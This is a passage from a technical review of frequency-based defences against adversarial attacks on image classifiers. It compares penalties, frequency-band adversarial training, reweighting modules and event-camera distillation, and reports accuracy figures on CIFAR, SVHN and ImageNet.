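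The low-frequency penalty also raised accuracy under the 50-step attack from 0.01% to 46.3%. It appears to do this by preventing a collapse that often occurs in one-step adversarial training. Without the penalty, the network classified 85% of images correctly under the one-step attack it had trained on, but almost none under the 50-step attack. The gain may not reflect a large causal effect of frequency, because GradAlign, which prevents the same collapse by keeping the gradient consistent between nearby points, reached 47.0% without any reference to frequency. Ordinary multi-step adversarial training reached 49.6%. On SVHN the frequency penalty was unreliable, averaging 19.6% with a spread of 16 points between runs, compared with 46.6% for GradAlign.

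*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* penalises the share of the gradient's energy that falls in unwanted rings of the spectrum. For 224-pixel images, the low band ends at about 37 cycles per image and the high band begins at about 75. Another version rewards spreading sensitivity evenly across all rings. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained on 25 ImageNet classes, with corruptions at severity 2 of 5.

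| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 59.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% | 74.1% |
| Favouring low frequencies | 83.8% | 71.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 75.5% |
| Favouring high frequencies | 87.3% | 60.4% | 51.1% | 49.8% | 77.8% |
| Even spread | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% | 78.1% |
| Gaussian noise augmentation | 84.8% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 71.4% |
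| Adversarial training | 81.8% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 18.5% | 79.0% |

Favouring low frequencies improved performance on blurred images, as expected, and did not reduce it in fog or at low contrast. Adversarial training also concentrates sensitivity at low frequencies, but it reduced performance in fog by 31 points. A low-frequency bias is therefore not enough to cause that loss. The result fits better with the possibility raised earlier, that training on added perturbations makes a network ignore faint variation at any frequency.

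The even spread gave the best results on clean, foggy and low-contrast images. Ordinary regularisation may explain part of the improvement, because the training set was small and favouring middle or high frequencies also raised accuracy on clean images.

On small images, restricting a network to low frequencies lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 62.5% on CIFAR-100. But the restricted CIFAR-10 network still classified 78.3% of images correctly after a low-pass filter of radius 5, compared with 18.6% for the standard-trained network.

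The penalty also allows much higher accuracy on normal images than filtering the training images does. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on whole images with a penalty favouring middle frequencies classified about 90% of normal images correctly, compared with about 33% for a network trained only on the middle frequencies.

Adversarial perturbations against these networks shifted with the penalty, concentrating in the middle frequencies when it favoured those. Because this penalty, like Chan's, acts on proportions, a network can satisfy it by becoming more sensitive to the favoured band instead of less sensitive to the others. The penalty therefore changes which frequencies the network is most vulnerable to, but may not make it more robust.

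### Adversarial training on chosen frequencies

Adversarial training reduces a model's sensitivity in absolute terms, so restricting the training perturbations to one frequency band tests which frequencies need that reduction. Maiya and colleagues found that networks learn to withstand attacks in the band they train on. Training on middle or high frequencies protected networks against attacks from a fairly broad range of frequencies, while training on low frequencies protected them against a narrower range.

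They also trained ten networks per dataset on mixtures of low- and high-frequency perturbations. Each step of the training attack was

δ = λ · α · sign(g_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(g_high)

where α is the step size, and g_low and g_high are the parts of the gradient in the lower and upper half of the 64 frequencies of an 8-by-8 cosine transform. A higher λ shifts the training perturbations towards low frequencies.

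On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ generally increased robustness and lowered clean accuracy, so Maiya and colleagues propose using λ to trade one against the other. But on ImageNet, robustness dropped sharply at λ = 0.9, which they attribute to neglect of frequencies just above the halfway point. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, because a network trained almost entirely on low-frequency perturbations remains vulnerable to perturbations at the high frequencies it uses.

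The weight λ also changes the step size. A pixel moves by α where the two signs agree, but by only |2λ − 1| · α where they disagree. The second quantity is zero at λ = ½, so the training attack is weakest in the middle of the range. This effect is symmetric around ½, so it cannot produce the steady trends on the larger datasets, though it may distort the curves.

In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues divided the budget unequally among four bands. Networks trained with more of the budget at low frequencies behaved most like those given ordinary adversarial training. Giving more to high frequencies produced better clean accuracy on every dataset except CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet-based datasets, where standard-trained networks are most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, training against high-frequency perturbations did not bring most of the robustness. This is evidence against fragile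 high-frequency features being the main problem everywhere.

### Reweighting frequencies inside the network

Filtering the input removes information that later layers might need. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* notes that one such method lowered clean accuracy by four to five points compared with ordinary adversarial training. According to the same paper, *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used a milder method, a training penalty based on the network's outputs for the original image and a low-pass copy.

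The paper's own method adjusts frequencies inside the network. After each main stage of a convolutional network, a small module splits the features x into a low-pass part x_low and the remainder, then outputs

α · x_low + (1 − α) · (x − x_low)

The network learns a weight α between 0.5 and 1 for each channel. The weights averaged 0.69 in the first stage of a Wide ResNet and 0.77 in the third, so the module passed high frequencies at about 45% and 30% of the strength of low ones, respectively.

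*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite diagnosis, treating adversarially trained networks' neglect of high frequencies as a defect. In its experiments, adding fine detail back to filtered images hardly improved these networks' accuracy. The paper adds a module that uses a fixed high-pass filter to map where the features contain fine detail. The module passes the features selected by this map through three extra convolutional layers and adds them back. A penalty keeps the network from giving the map too little weight, though the penalty's target still gives high frequencies only a tenth of the weight of low ones.

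Both papers tested their modules with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is standard for such comparisons. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a Wide ResNet (WRN-34-10) with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training.

| Adversarial training | Without module, 2023 paper | Weakening high frequencies | Without module, 2024 paper | Recalibrating high frequencies |
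|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.4% | 51.9% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| TRADES | 52.3% | 52.9% | 53.4% | 53.9% |
| AWP | 53.9% | 55.2% | 53.9% | 54.6% |

Recalibration and weakening modules have opposite aims, but both help by about 0.5 to 2 points. Recalibration gains more with ordinary adversarial training, and weakening gains more with AWP. It is hard to attribute either gain to the direction of the frequency change.

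The ablations support the same conclusion. The 2023 paper fixed α at several values in a ResNet-18 and measured accuracy under a 20-step attack. Accuracy was 53.2% at α = 0.1, which strongly favours high frequencies, and 54.2% at α = 0.9, which strongly favours low ones. It was 53.9% at α = 0.5, which halves every feature and so favours neither, and 54.8% with learned weights. These figures seem to come from the TRADES version, whose baseline without the module was 52.5%. If so, more than half of the module's gain appeared at α = 0.5, without any reweighting of frequencies.

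Lowering the module's cutoff parameter from 0.5 to 0.125 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 50.1% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 82.6% to 80.3%.

In the ablation by Zhang, Weng and colleagues, the extra layers raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 47.8%, and the penalty against low-frequency bias raised it to 48.3%. They also trained the network on only the "high-frequency" or only the "low-frequency" features and got 46.3% and 46.1%. This shows that features around detailed regions can support a robust classifier, but not that fine detail can be as robust as coarse structure. The module separates the features by multiplying them by a map, position by position, so the "high-frequency" set still contains slow variation wherever the map is strong.

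Gains were larger on some harder or higher-resolution data. With AWP, recalibration raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.9% to 31.5% on CIFAR-100, and from 57.1% to 60.7% on Imagenette with a ResNet-18. It also improved accuracy under attacks transferred from other networks, by 0.2 to 2.2 points for the Wide ResNet. This makes it less likely that the module only obstructs the attacker's gradient.

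### How much frequency methods add to other improvements

The scores in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* allow a rough comparison between its frequency module and other ways of improving robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training raises a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from about zero to 47.4%, and AWP raises it to 50.2%. Using AWP with the larger WRN-34-10 gives 53.9%, and the frequency module adds another 1.3 points to that.

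An even larger network, WRN-70-16, reached 57.6% with AWP and the module. LAS-AWP, a method that learns how to attack the network during training and has no frequency-based component, scored within 0.01 percentage points of that result. An earlier adversarially trained network of the same size had scored 57.2%. None of the three used additional training data.

On this evidence, adversarial training provides nearly all of the robustness, network size adds several points, and frequency reweighting adds about one. The reweighting modules need little computation, so they may still be worth adding to adversarial training, but they do not replace it.

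### Attacks with different spectra

Frequency may be more useful for telling attacks apart. A network trained against both small pixel perturbations and large colour shifts often resists one well and the other poorly. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives a geometric reason. To classify an image with a given margin C, the gradient needs a large enough component along some direction u that matters for the task. The shortest such gradient has length C/‖u‖. If the gradient must also have no component along any direction in a set V, such as all small colour changes, the minimum length becomes C divided by the distance from u to V. When u is 30 degrees from V, that distance is half of ‖u‖, so the gradient must be twice as long and a small ℓ2 perturbation does twice the damage.

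V could equally be a band of spatial frequencies. Suppose an image has two coefficients, a low-frequency one of 4 and a high-frequency one of 0.2, and both point to the right label. Ignoring the faint coefficient lengthens the minimum gradient by only about 0.1%, while ignoring the strong one makes it 20 times as long. By this argument, insensitivity to faint detail reduces robustness elsewhere only slightly, but insensitivity to strong coarse structure reduces it a great deal. The calculation holds only for small perturbations and doesn't cover images on which the two coefficients disagree.

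Xie and colleagues found that pixel perturbations have more energy at high spatial frequencies and colour attacks have more at low ones. Their defence uses a small classifier to guess the type of attack from the image, then applies frequency masks and convolutional layers specialised for that type. The choice between layers has no useful gradient, like rounding in JPEG, so they gave the attacks a smooth substitute for it. The table compares the defence on CIFAR-100 with RAMP and MNG, two methods for training against several attacks at once.

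| Method | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| Frequency decoupling | 13.6% | 37.4% |

Against an adversary free to choose the attack, accuracy is at most 13.6% with frequency decoupling, compared with 4.7% for MNG and 2.9% for RAMP. But training against the ℓ∞ attack alone gives about 25.5%, so frequency decoupling loses nearly half of that robustness in exchange for a more balanced defence. Its gains also depend on the attacks having distinct spectra. An attacker who confines a pixel perturbation to low frequencies would reduce the spectral difference that the classifier relies on.

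### Learning edges from event cameras

*The Shape of Events* changes which high-frequency information a network uses. An event camera records changes in brightness instead of full pictures, so it responds strongly to moving edges and hardly at all to uniform areas. The teacher network was a ResNet-34 trained on event recordings of ImageNet pictures, and the student was a second ResNet-34 trained on the ordinary pictures. The student learned from both the true labels and the teacher's predicted probabilities.

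The student was more robust to high-frequency noise than an ordinary network and relied more on shape. It was also more accurate on greyscale images (64.6% compared with 62.4%), even though it was less accurate on normal images (69.7% compared with 73.9%).

Learning from a teacher trained on event images reduced the student's sensitivity to high-frequency noise, even though fine detail makes up more of the energy in event images than in photographs. In the paper's measurements, power falls roughly as 1/f^1.5 in event images and 1/f^2.5 in photographs. The paper's explanation is that the student learned to ignore texture and rely more on edges, although both contain high frequencies. Consistent with this explanation, the student kept more of its accuracy under strong JPEG compression, which removes texture, but less under strong pixelation, which breaks up edges.

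The student is only slightly robust to adversarial attacks. It outperformed the ordinary network only for ℓ∞ budgets of up to 1 brightness step, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the paper makes no claims about larger budgets or AutoAttack. Within that range, networks that learned from greyscale or black-and-white teachers did worse than the student, so ignoring colour does not fully explain the benefit.
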